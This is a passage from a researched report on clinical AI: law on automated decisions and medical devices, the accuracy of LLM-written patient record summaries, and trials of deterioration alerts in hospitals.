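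*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice, began when a lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for her data. It gave her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only sent information and that its business partners made the decisions.

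The judges found that all three conditions were met. They read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. They found the processing automated because SCHUFA was profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. They found the effect significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, and according to the German court, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Producing the score was therefore itself an automated decision. The judges reasoned that otherwise an agency could avoid the article by calling its score a preparatory step, and the applicant could not get an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked.

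The court ruled on credit scoring, so applying the judgment to hospitals is an inference, but the parallel is clear. The regulation's definition of profiling covers health, and a 12% risk of deterioration is a probability about a person. If an audit found that staff called the emergency team on 390 of the 400 occasions when the software prompted them to, a patient's lawyer could argue that they drew strongly on the score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, stresses that the SCHUFA result depended on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. By the same reasoning, a hospital could be making automated decisions while another with identical software was not, because their staff used the scores differently.

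There are good objections to applying the SCHUFA ruling to hospital scores. Nurses may act in line with a score because they can see that the patient is ill, and an agreement rate cannot distinguish this from deference to the score. The emergency team examines the patient before treating her, whereas a bank may refuse a loan without any comparable check. A hospital that calculates its own scores can explain them to patients, so the gap in protection that worried the judges is smaller, unless the vendor keeps the weights secret as SCHUFA did.

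The inference is strongest for patients with low scores. When the software ranks a woman ninth and nobody comes for nearly three hours, no clinician has examined her and agreed that she can wait. If the score counted as a decision, the hospital could use it only under one of the exceptions, which are narrow for health data. It would need safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent, which a feverish, confused patient cannot give, or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The hospital would also owe the patient meaningful information about the logic involved.

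### United Kingdom: when a summary is a device

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also start from the maker's intended purpose, and cover software intended for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces them, says in its guidance on stand-alone software that decision support is usually a device when it applies automated reasoning, even a simple calculation. Software that only provides information to a professional, who then relies on their own knowledge, may not be a device, but software that interprets data may be one if the professional does not review the raw data.

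That last condition is awkward for summaries, because hospitals buy them to spare doctors from reading the raw notes. NHS England applied this reasoning to a related product in April 2025, in guidance on ambient scribes, which listen to consultations and write them up. It said that a scribe that only transcribes is probably not a medical device, but that one that summarises with generative AI probably is. It later told NHS organisations that scribes that summarise need at least class I status, the lowest class of device. The same reasoning seems to apply to a tool that summarises a ward record.

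The manufacturer of a class I device declares for itself that the product meets the requirements and registers it with the MHRA, and no outside body inspects the evidence first. A class I label therefore means that someone has accepted legal responsibility for the product, but its summaries may never have been independently checked for how often they omit a diagnosis. The MHRA set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

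British data protection law has moved away from the wording of the SCHUFA case. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. It is doubtful that a nurse who forwards every alert without looking at the patient would count as meaningfully involved.

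### What the rules leave to the hospital

Most of these duties fall on the product's maker, who has to show what the software used, explain its limits and, in the EU from 2028, make it possible to overrule. A hospital can buy a product that meets these requirements and then require antibiotics at a score of 7, without exceptions. The FDA's criteria would not cover that policy, because they concern software functions and the policy does not change the software.

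Article 26 of the AI Act requires hospitals to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Omnibus postponed this duty along with the rest. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on staff AI literacy, which already applies. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual.

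The largest matter the law leaves to hospitals is whether clinicians have time to check a summary. The FDA accepts that a clinician without time cannot review a recommendation, but it judges this by the urgency of the task the maker intends. A summary intended for unhurried use passes this test even if the doctor reading it has no time to check the notes behind it. Device law in the three jurisdictions does not set a number of patients per reviewing doctor or require hospitals to measure how often staff open the record behind a summary.

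## Written summaries of the record: how they are made and where they fail

Premise 2 of the review argument requires a written summary to show what it is based on. Whether it can do so depends on how the software turns the record into a paragraph. The software can lose or change a fact at any step, and the reader can see only some of the steps.

A well-documented example is Scout, which the Duke Institute for Health Innovation built and runs for Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) says that Scout answers questions about one patient at a time, links every claim to its source, and does not diagnose or recommend treatment. As described, this design fits premise 2 closely.

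### From the record to a paragraph

A doctor opens Scout inside the patient's chart and types a task, called a prompt, such as "summarise this admission". Scout keeps no memory of earlier tasks, and Duke's security testers tried and failed to extract data across patients.

The user also decides how much of the record Scout searches by setting a time range, choosing hospital visits, and adding optional data such as laboratory values and records from other hospitals. Until mid-2026, Scout also offered the patient's entire history, which users chose for nearly a third of tasks in May. Those tasks cost a median of $1.51 in model fees, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window. Duke's leaders wanted lower running costs, so the team phased the option out by July and replaced it with a two-year window. Users can still search the full history by typing in the dates.

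With the two-year window, Scout would not receive a three-year-old clinic letter, even if no other entry mentioned the hypothetical patient's kidney disease. Her doctor would have to notice the window's dates and wonder what the earlier records contain.

Scout then searches the window. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) describes a main language model that reads the task, plans the work and hands parts of it to helper programs. One helper finds relevant passages in the notes, and another selects the blood results to fetch. If the search for blood results leaves out kidney function, the main model gets no indication that the result exists.

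Other teams shorten the record before the model drafts anything. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026) reports on a London hospital group that excluded some nursing notes and board-round entries because its resident doctors found them less useful for a discharge summary. That may be sensible for a letter to a family doctor, but it would be riskier for a summary used on the ward, where a nurse's note may be the first record that a patient seems confused. When the notes were too long for GPT-4, the team split them into five pieces and had the model remove repetition, so the model was editing the source before it began summarising. The default content filter also blocked some prompts because of violent language in the notes, until the team changed the settings. This presumably affected patients admitted after an assault the most.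 *AgenticSum* (2026) describes a similar first stage, in which software selects sentences and passes only those on for drafting.

MedAgentBrief, a Stanford system that summarises hospital stays, writes its first draft from only two documents, the doctor's admission note and the last progress note. It then revises the draft by working through the notes in date order (*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, 2025). The first draft therefore reflects what doctors thought at the start and end of the stay, and anything that happened in between has to be added during revision.

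Scout's helpers keep the identifier of every entry they use, so the software can attach a source link to each claim. Clicking the link opens an "evidence card" with the passage or data point behind the claim. ChatEHR, a chat tool that Stanford Medicine built into its own record, went live without such links. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) lists them among planned improvements.

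Many systems also check the draft before anyone sees it. Scout confirms that it has evidence before it answers, MedAgentBrief makes a last pass to find and deal with unsupported claims, and AgenticSum rewrites weakly supported passages. These checks test whether the record supports the statements in the draft, so they can correct or delete a statement but are poorly suited to finding omissions.

The last step is the clinician's edit, which is a definite stage for a discharge summary because a doctor has to sign it. But only 14.5% of Scout tasks asked for a clinical document or note. Users mostly wanted a summary, a timeline or a direct answer to read, and nobody signs those. The doctor only reads them, so any review leaves no trace in the record.

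### What the Scout trial measured

Duke tested Scout in a crossover trial. Twenty clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each completed five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record, so each person served as their own comparison. Each case involved filling in a template from a real chart, for example to prepare a kidney transplant candidate's case for a team meeting. Average completion time fell 37.6% with Scout, from 9.7 minutes to 6.0.

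Senior physicians then scored the completed templates from 0 to 10 without knowing which had involved Scout. The researchers had decided in advance to call Scout "non-inferior" if scores with it were very unlikely to be more than half a point lower than scores without it. Scout met this standard on accuracy (8.28 with Scout, 8.08 without), relevance and completeness, and was clearly better on completeness (8.23 against 7.39).

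These scores measure work that participants handed in after checking it, so they are evidence about a clinician and Scout together. This makes the trial one of the more direct tests of the review argument, and the result is favourable, but so were the conditions. Participants had one task, were told to verify the output, and could stop the clock when they felt comfortable with the result. The templates also helped, because a form with a line for existing illnesses shows a missing kidney disease as a blank or a suspiciously short answer, while a request to "summarise this admission" has no such line. None of the seven tasks was a ward round or a shift handover.

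Participants rated their own performance about five points lower out of 100 when they used Scout, but the graders did not find it worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of facts they have found themselves. Lower confidence could be useful on a ward if it led staff to check more.

### Prompts that spread, and two defects

Between September 2025 and early August 2026, 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks. Two-thirds of them started after 9 July, when Duke opened it to 8,306 physicians, residents and other senior practitioners, who first had to complete a course of about 11 minutes. Registered nurses had access only through the earlier trial and pilots. Yeh and colleagues did not measure accuracy again during the roll-out, so the evidence on quality still comes from the trial's 20 participants and a small review of outputs.

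Scout is not allowed to give diagnosis or treatment advice, but users still ask it for judgements. About 15% of tasks asked it to evaluate or derive something, such as a score, eligibility decision, risk assessment or recommendation. Among registered nurses, the figure was 43%. These percentages count requests and don't show how Scout replied.

Users can save a prompt and share it with colleagues, but a flaw in the wording of a shared prompt affects many patients. Duke therefore asks for more evidence as a saved prompt reaches more people.

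| Stage | Users | What the prompt needs |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | Nothing beyond Scout's own approval; the user checks every output |
| Trial | About 1–5 | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least 5 patient cases |
| Limited launch | About 6–20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, with safety added to the criteria, plus teaching material and central review |
| Duke Approved | All eligible users | Governance approval, then continuing automated fact checks, consistency checks and audits by a language model |

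The early stages can catch common faults but may miss rare ones. If a prompt causes a serious omission in one summary out of 20, there is a 77% chance that the fault won't appear in tests on five patients, and a 21% chance that it won't appear in tests on 30. Duke's thresholds have not been independently validated.

By August, users had run 752 saved prompts a total of 15,322 times, and two of those prompts had completed the final stage. Saved prompts accounted for only 19% of tasks. The rest used wording that users typed or pasted, which the stages do not cover. For nearly everything Scout produced, the only check on each output was the person reading it. Yeh and colleagues defend letting users write their own prompts. When Duke restricted who could write them, staff kept prompts in personal documents that nobody could monitor. A saved prompt has an identifier and a log of every response,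 so the institute can find out who was affected if a defect emerges. That is a good reason to prefer logging, though it helps patients only after the fact.

Such a system can fail while it appears to work. In May 2026, testing revealed that one of Scout's helpers could start to return evidence and then break down. The software checked for evidence only once, after the helper's turn, so the main model could in principle write an answer with no evidence behind it, which the design is supposed to prevent. The team moved the check to just before the answer and added two tests that run before every release.

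The other defect concerned doses. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a discharge summary prompt found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the errors. In an invented example, a note reads "furosemide 40 mg, increased by 20 mg to 60 mg", and the summary gives a total of 120 mg. Doctors do prescribe 120 mg of this diuretic, so the error would not stand out. A source link would open the right note, but the reader would have to work out the dose again to see the mistake.

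The team told the model to copy medicine information word for word and not to calculate doses. No faulty output reached a patient's chart. The team first added the correction to the prompt under evaluation and extended it to all users by June, but more than 200 staff had been using Scout for their own questions since the previous year. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete record of incidents, so it is unclear whether anyone encountered the same error earlier.

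### Counting false statements

Checking a summary against a whole record takes so long that researchers usually have a language model do it. VeriFact, a widely copied method published in 2025, breaks a summary into separate claims, finds the passages in the record closest in meaning to each claim, and asks a model whether those passages support it. An unsupported claim counts as a hallucination if nothing in the record corresponds to it, or as an inaccuracy if the record contradicts it.

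Stanford used a version of this method on ChatEHR. Its researchers checked 719 summaries from a 10% sample of conversations between 9 September and 1 December 2025. The software split each summary and the patient's record into 500-character pieces, retrieved up to 200 similar pieces of the record for each piece of the summary, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The model flagged an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary, and at most one unsupported claim in half of the summaries. A pilot that July produced similar averages of 0.74 and 1.75.

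Shah and colleagues reviewed the pilot errors by hand and found mostly mistakes in the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done what, and the general direction of care. In one case type, a set of lung investigations became heart investigations. In an earlier Stanford pilot in 2024, which is closer to ward work, AI drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses. The nurses who evaluated them found only one in eight usable.

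The reliability of these numbers depends on the judge. Duke applied the same prompts to Scout's answers to all 70 trial cases, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, and counted 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies. People then checked the judge's work on five patients, whose summaries contained 187 claims. The reviewers agreed with the judge on all 170 claims it had passed, but found that the record supported 11 of the 17 it had flagged. The judge's mistakes included missing passages that Scout had cited correctly and marking fair paraphrases as errors.

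Two of the six remaining claims were true but lacked a proper link. The other four either relied on old information that a newer note contradicted or put a symptom under the wrong heading. The reviewers found no claim that Scout had made up.

Nearly two-thirds of the judge's alarms were therefore false. If the same share of alarms in the ChatEHR study were false, the true rate there would be about 0.8 unsupported claims per summary instead of 2.33. This is only illustrative, because the two studies used different judges and records, and the estimate rests on only 17 alarms from five patients. The perfect score on the 170 passed claims needs the same caution. Even if the claims were independent, that result would be compatible with nearly 2% of passed claims being false. With more than 30 claims per summary, that could mean about one undetected error for every two summaries.

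### What a source link cannot show

VeriFact's larger limitation is that it misses omissions, because it checks only the claims in the summary. Someone who knows the patient has to look for omissions to count them.

Writing a discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Stanford University (2026), so a decent draft is appealing. In 2025, Stanford's hospital tried MedAgentBrief, which drafts these summaries, on a live ward. Over ten weeks the system emailed 11 physicians new drafts for their patients each night, producing 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges. The physicians used the text in 57% of those discharges. They also rated 100 drafts, and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They considered 88% of the drafts to have no potential for harm. One seemed likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators later concluded that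 it posed no risk.

The ratings probably overstate the quality of the drafts. Of the 100 ratings, 88 were of drafts the physicians had chosen to use, and 12 came from the 165 discharges where they had not. Physicians could also report only the omissions they noticed. They were treating the patients, so they could compare the draft with what they remembered, which a registrar called at 3 am or the family doctor who receives the letter could not do.

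TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the study's description of omissions in the drafts. Some left out plans for stable long-term conditions, and some gave a detail too little emphasis. Others did not convey that the diagnosis was uncertain or that doctors were still considering an alternative. The researchers concluded that physicians could identify these omissions on review and that none had changed immediate decisions.

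Each of these errors could harm the woman with a NEWS2 of 7. A summary of an acute illness tends to leave out stable long-term conditions such as her kidney disease. Suppose also that the admitting doctor wrote "probable pneumonia, clot on the lung not excluded, scan if no better by morning", and overnight the summariser turned this into "admitted with pneumonia, on antibiotics". Fever, a quick pulse and slightly low oxygen fit either diagnosis. The table shows what her doctor would find on clicking the source link for this error and others.

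| Error | Example from her summary | What the source link opens |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "Allergic to penicillin", though no entry mentions an allergy | No entry, or one that does not mention it |
| Inaccuracy | "Pulse 121" | The chart, which reads 112 |
| Outdated statement | "Takes a daily blood pressure tablet", which a doctor stopped yesterday | An old letter that agrees with the summary |
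| Omission | Kidney disease is missing | There is no sentence and so no link |
| Lost uncertainty | "Admitted with pneumonia" | The admission note, with the doubt a few words further on |

A source link works well for the first two errors because a reader who follows it finds that the evidence is missing or different. It works less well for an outdated statement, because the linked entry supports the claim and the entry that contradicts it is somewhere else. The reader's only warning is the date on the evidence card. Outdated statements were one of the two kinds of real error that the reviewers found in Scout's output, so even a system that links everything can give a reader false reassurance.

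If the summary leaves out the kidney disease, it has no link to it for the doctor to click, so she could find it only by reading the record herself or asking a separate question about it. Other checks may still catch it, since a blood test will show poor kidney function and a pharmacist may query the dose.

Fewer such safeguards catch a summary that leaves out uncertainty, and this omission matters most for judgement because it hides the question the doctor is there to answer. If the woman is no better by morning, a doctor who knows about the possible clot orders the scan, while one who has read only "pneumonia" is more likely to change the antibiotic because he doesn't know there was an alternative. Once he writes "pneumonia, not responding" in the notes, the source link in the next summary can lead to a doctor's note that states the diagnosis without any doubt.

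Software can also find facts that people miss. A ChatEHR user described a lymph node biopsy on which almost 70 stains had failed to settle the diagnosis, until the tool found an earlier diagnosis from another hospital. Early Scout users also reported finding information they had overlooked in their own reading. A summary can help clinicians discover what is in a record even though it is an unreliable way to confirm that something is absent.

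### Grading what is missing

Some grading methods try to cover omissions. The PDSQI-9 is a form on which clinicians rate a summary of clinical notes on nine qualities, including whether it is accurate, thorough, useful and properly cited. A summary that leaves out a patient's kidney disease loses marks for thoroughness, but only if the grader has read the notes closely enough to know about the disease. This makes the form slow to use well, so hospitals that want to grade thousands of summaries have an incentive to let a language model fill it in.

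MedFactEval, the grading method that Stanford researchers developed alongside MedAgentBrief, has clinicians list the key facts for a patient in advance. Several language models then vote on whether each fact appears in the summary. This lets software count omissions, but only of facts on the list. The misleading summary would pass if the clinicians had listed "pneumonia" but not "clot not excluded".

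Graders also vary in how they treat uncertainty. Under the ChatEHR judge's instructions, changing a "probable" diagnosis to "definite" counts as an inaccuracy. Keeping the word "probable" but omitting the competing diagnosis would not, because everything in the summary is still supported. A hospital that compares two products by their hallucination rates could therefore choose the one that is worse at conveying doubt.

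### Comparisons with summaries written by doctors

Doctors' own summaries also have omissions and errors, so an imperfect model can still be an improvement. Imperial College London reports a comparison of summaries from 1,294 hospital stays, half drafted by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and half originally written by clinicians. Twelve doctors who regularly write such summaries assessed them without knowing which were which. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, against 70% of the clinicians', and found fewer potentially harmful omissions and errors in the AI versions, though some still contained incorrect information.

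Researchers at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York studied longer and more complicated stays, of 7 to 21 days. Hospital and primary care physicians compared both versions for 60 stays and preferred the AI summary in 95% of them, according to HeadTopics' *AI Discharge Summaries Improve Accuracy And Clinician Satisfaction At Stony Brook*. They also found fewer omissions in the AI versions, according to UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries*. Both kinds of summary contained errors, and the reviewers' estimates of how harmful these were did not differ significantly between the two. But a study of 60 stays could easily miss a difference in rare but serious errors.

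Other comparisons are less favourable to AI. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 stays of 3 to 6 days in San Francisco. Blinded reviewers rated the physicians' and the model's summaries as similar in quality but found more errors in the model's. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* covers 292 pairs, which eight blinded clinicians assessed at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. The AI versions were less complete than the doctors' but equally correct and more concise. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%.

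The length of stay may explain part of the disagreement. A doctor can easily remember a four-day admission but has to reconstruct a three-week one from hundreds of entries, and software has the advantage there. The models and instructions also differed, so a hospital cannot assume that Imperial's 92% applies to the product it is buying.

All four studies concern discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, usually after settling on a diagnosis. A summary for the night registrar has to describe the woman on her second evening, when the clot is still only a possibility and nobody has ordered the scan. High scores on discharge summaries are weak evidence that the same software would convey that uncertainty.

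## Alerts and risk displays: what happens when no response is required

A written summary can mislead a doctor who has already decided to read about a patient, whereas an alert or risk display has to bring staff to a patient they would otherwise have left until later. The argument that clinician review makes these tools safe covers only the harm from wrong warnings. If a clinician checks each warning before acting, a false one wastes a few minutes, but a true one helps the patient only if somebody responds. Studies at several hospitals have examined whether warnings help patients when staff are free to ignore them, and the results conflict.

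### Training a deterioration model

Before developers can fit a risk model to past admissions, they have to decide what counted as deterioration in each. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 models that hospitals have put into use. Eleven counted death in hospital, nine counted an unplanned transfer to intensive care and four counted cardiac arrest. Most merged several events into one label. Developers then choose a window, such as the 24 hours before the event, and mark every set of readings inside it as a warning sign.

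The choice of label matters because a transfer to intensive care depends partly on whether a doctor noticed the patient and whether a bed was free. A model trained on transfers therefore partly predicts what staff at that hospital used to do. A patient who became dangerously ill but recovered on the ward counts in the training data as someone who stayed well.

The 12 models also use very different information, from four variables to 111. Few ward patients have every blood test every day, so developers must decide how to fill the gaps. Three models used the median value from past patients, and one assumed that a missing result was normal. If the invented woman on the medical ward has had no kidney tests since she arrived, a model that assumes normal results will treat her kidneys as healthy. Van der Vegt and colleagues found that most developers justified such choices without referring to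 earlier research or competing models.

### From a risk to an alert

A risk score triggers an alert when it crosses a threshold that someone has set. Epic's Deterioration Index, which hundreds of hospitals use, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a hospital might choose to alert staff at 65. A lower threshold identifies more of the patients who will deteriorate but also alerts staff about more of those who won't.

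Most alerts are false at any practical threshold, because few patients deteriorate. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, studied 362,926 admissions to the seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven system in Connecticut. In 4.6% of them, the patient went directly from a ward to intensive care or died on a ward. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that it raises an alert for 60% of the patients who deteriorate. Suppose also that its specificity is 90%, so it raises no alert for 90% of the patients who don't. For 1,000 admissions at the Yale New Haven rate, the results would be:

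| | Patient deteriorates | Patient does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 28 | 95 | 123 |
| No alert | 18 | 859 | 877 |
| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

Only 28 of the 123 alerts, or 23%, are true. The other 95 are false because the model wrongly flags about one in ten of the 954 patients who stay well. A stricter threshold, with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 97%, would give about 18 true alerts and 29 false ones, but the model would miss 28 deteriorating patients instead of 18. The share of true alerts also falls when fewer patients deteriorate. Van der Vegt and colleagues put the rate at about 2% of American inpatients, at which the original threshold would give 12 true alerts and 98 false ones.

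Real scores perform no better than this. Edelson and colleagues compared three commercial AI scores with three simple ones on the same patients, setting the thresholds to match a total of 5 or 7 on NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2. At the lower setting, between 6.3% and 17.3% of readings above the threshold came within 24 hours of a deterioration. At the higher setting, the range was 14.5% to 23.3%. These percentages count single readings, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table, where one alert represents a whole admission.

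The best of the six scores was eCART, a commercial machine learning model. At the lower setting, it would have flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS while finding only 66 fewer deteriorations, so it would have taken much less staff attention. But NEWS, which a nurse can add up on paper, beat the other two AI scores, so a hospital that replaces a paper score with AI can end up with worse warnings. One of those two, Epic's index, gave a median warning of one hour at the higher setting, compared with eight hours for NEWS.

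"False" is also too harsh a label for some of these alerts. A patient with a 23% risk is five times as likely to deteriorate as the average patient, and most doctors would want to know about her. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient in time to prevent deterioration, that alert is also recorded as false. Figures from a ward where staff respond to a model will therefore make the model look less accurate than it is.

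### Ignoring alerts

Staff who keep finding nothing wrong when they check alerts respond more slowly to later ones, or stop responding. This is called alert fatigue, and it is partly a sensible adjustment, since a nurse who ignored every alert in the example would be right 95 times out of 123. But the same habit would lead her to ignore the 28 correct alerts, which is under-reliance.

Under-reliance on optional alerts is hard to measure. At Inha University Hospital in South Korea, software called DeepCARS estimates the risk of cardiac arrest from four vital signs, and staff may choose whether to respond to its alerts. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepCARS raised alerts in 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions during 2023. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 48.4%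 of those cases. Of the 1,497 patients for whom staff took no such action, 31 had a cardiac arrest on the ward. Judged by arrests alone, staff were right not to act in nearly 98% of these cases. The 31 may include real failures to respond, but the response rate alone doesn't show how many.

Hospitals usually limit alert fatigue by sending fewer alerts. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the alert threshold by the workload it creates. But a threshold based on staffing will be stricter on a ward with fewer nurses, where patients are already more likely to go unobserved.

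### Two displays with opposite results

A risk display interrupts nobody, which makes it the most purely advisory kind of warning. Two large randomised trials have tested such displays.

*Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, published in 2021, describes the design of a University of Virginia trial of CoMET (Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories) on an 85-bed heart ward. The software combines heart monitor signals, laboratory results and vital signs to show how each patient's risk is changing, and updates the display every 15 minutes. Every two months the researchers randomly chose which groups of rooms would have the display. Research staff joined ward rounds to explain it, and nurses looked at the score when they took vital signs. The researchers did not require any response, but the guidelines suggested that if the score rose by two or more points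 within three hours, the nurse assess the patient and consider telling a doctor. The researchers expected an individual nurse to encounter such a rise about once every three shifts, which they considered infrequent enough to avoid alert fatigue.

*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, February 2026) covered 10,422 inpatient visits. The display did not increase the hours that patients spent free of deterioration in their first 21 days. Among patients who deteriorated, those with the display had more event-free hours beforehand, but the difference could have been due to chance. Patients whose score spiked stayed in hospital for 6.8 days, against 3.4 for others. That suggests the score was detecting real illness, though a longer stay also gives a score more time to spike.

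A serious weakness of the trial is that clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with the display, and the researchers stopped following those patients at that point. Keim-Malpass and colleagues say that sicker patients tended to move towards the display. If so, the ordinary beds lost some of the patients most likely to deteriorate, which would make ordinary care look better than it was and could hide a benefit of the display. The planned size of the trial allowed for losing 11% of patients, but extra patients cannot correct the bias when losses depend on how ill people are. The moves also suggest that staff thought the display was worth having for the patients who worried them.

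The CONCERN trial also used a display that required no response. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised 74 units in four American hospitals in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025. On half of the units, a green, yellow or red icon appeared beside each patient's name in the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. It did not interrupt them, and the hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help. Across 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 35.6% lower on the units with the icon.

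CONCERN's model looks for signs in the charting that a nurse is worried. The supplement to the published version, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2025), gives two examples. In one, a nurse takes vital signs every two hours when the unit's policy is every six. In the other, a nurse withholds a scheduled heart medicine because the patient's pulse, usually about 90, has dropped to around 60.

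The invented woman shows why this could help. Earlier in the evening, when she scored 4 on NEWS2, the schedule called for observations every four to six hours. An uneasy nurse might have checked her every hour anyway. The extra checks themselves would not have raised her score, and the doctor working down a list of 30 patients would not have known about them. CONCERN could have turned her icon yellow. Clicking the icon lists the factors behind the colour and the data behind each factor, so the display shows more of its basis than a bare percentage would.

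CONCERN passes nurses' judgement on to doctors, which may be why staff responded without being told to. The signal therefore depends on nurses continuing to form their own views. If they came to trust a green icon and made fewer extra checks, the model would have less information. The researchers expected that charting habits might change and planned to update the model every three months, but decided this was unnecessary after an interim analysis at the first site. A year at each site may be too short to detect such a change.

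The size of the benefit is less certain than the headline figure suggests. According to the 2024 preprint, the analysis followed each patient only until the first bad event. Death was the first event in 181 of 33,024 stays on the display units and 265 of 27,869 on the others, or about 5.5 and 9.5 per 1,000. A patient whom staff moved urgently to intensive care, and who died there a week later, would count as a transfer, not a death. Unplanned transfers rose by 24.9% on the display units, so part of the gap in deaths may reflect deaths that happened after a transfer and were not counted. Staff may also have moved patients earlier and saved some of them. The trial included intensive care units, nine with the display and 12 without. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for this, but the result still does not come from general wards alone.

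The rise in transfers makes CONCERN harder to compare with CoMET, because the Virginia researchers counted an emergency transfer to intensive care as a deterioration. If CoMET had led staff to move patients sooner, as CONCERN may have done, those transfers would have counted against it and could have offset any deaths it prevented.

An older trial gave the Virginia group good reason to expect a benefit. It displayed risk scores based on heart rhythm for more than 3,000 very small premature babies, and deaths fell by 20%. Moorman (2022), in *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, describes it as the first large randomised trial to show that such early detection could save lives. The main danger to those babies was sepsis, so a rising score suggested what to look for. On an adult ward, a rising score could mean a bleed, an infection, a failing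 heart or no new problem.

### Requiring a conversation

Stanford's hospital went further than displaying a score. From January 2021, when a patient on certain medical wards reached 65 on Epic's index, the software alerted both the nurse and the doctor, with instructions to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps, but no requirement to give any particular treatment. The hospital had found in its own validation that at this threshold only 20% of alerts were right and the index caught only 20% of deteriorations.

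Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) could not randomise patients in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, so they compared those whose highest scores fell just above or below the alert threshold of 65. Patients who peaked at 64 and 66 are much alike, but staff received an alert only for the second, so a sudden drop in bad outcomes at 65 is probably due to the alert and the meeting. Among 963 patients within seven points of the threshold, the researchers estimated that the share who needed an emergency team, went to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower when staff were alerted. The plausible range was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and the effect became uncertain when they included patients further from the threshold. Deaths hardly differed between the two groups.

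The design is good for a hospital that cannot run a trial, and there was no such drop at 65 before the programme began. But staff decide whether to call an emergency team. If the meeting has already brought a doctor to the patient, the nurse has less reason to call the team, so calls could fall even if the patient's illness took the same course. Gallo and colleagues also stress that they tested the model, the alert and the meeting as a package. Meetings between a nurse and a doctor about one patient in five, chosen by a paper score, might have worked as well.

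Other evidence for organised responses is also suggestive. Park and colleagues describe an American programme, reported in 2020, in which nurses working remotely reviewed the alerts instead of leaving them to ward staff. Deaths and intensive care admissions fell, but the programme also added staff and changed how teams worked, and Gallo and colleagues warn that it was not randomised. Sending someone an alert is not enough by itself. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of such tools, describes a randomised trial of 19,116 patients at one American hospital, published in 2013, in which a nurse manager received alerts in real time. Patients whose alerts went to the nurse manager were no less likely to die or go to intensive care.

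### Why the patients whose alerts staff acted on did better

The Korean study seems to offer a simple measure of the value of responding. Cardiac arrests occurred in 15 of the 1,409 patients whose alerts staff acted on (1.06%) and in 31 of the other 1,497 (2.07%). In the first group 1.70% of patients died in hospital, compared with 2.74% in the second. Park and colleagues conclude that alert-guided care was associated with fewer arrests and deaths, without extra staff.

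The comparison cannot show that the response caused the difference, because staff decided who received one. The hospital's emergency response team worked only on weekdays from 7 am to 6 pm, and many patients in the group without a response had been admitted outside those hours and may have received less attention of every kind. Patients in that group were also older and had worse scores on admission, although those who got a response had worse scores at the time of the alert. Park and colleagues adjusted for age, department, admission score and similar factors, but had no data on patients' other illnesses. They acknowledge that the team's limited hours may have affected the result.

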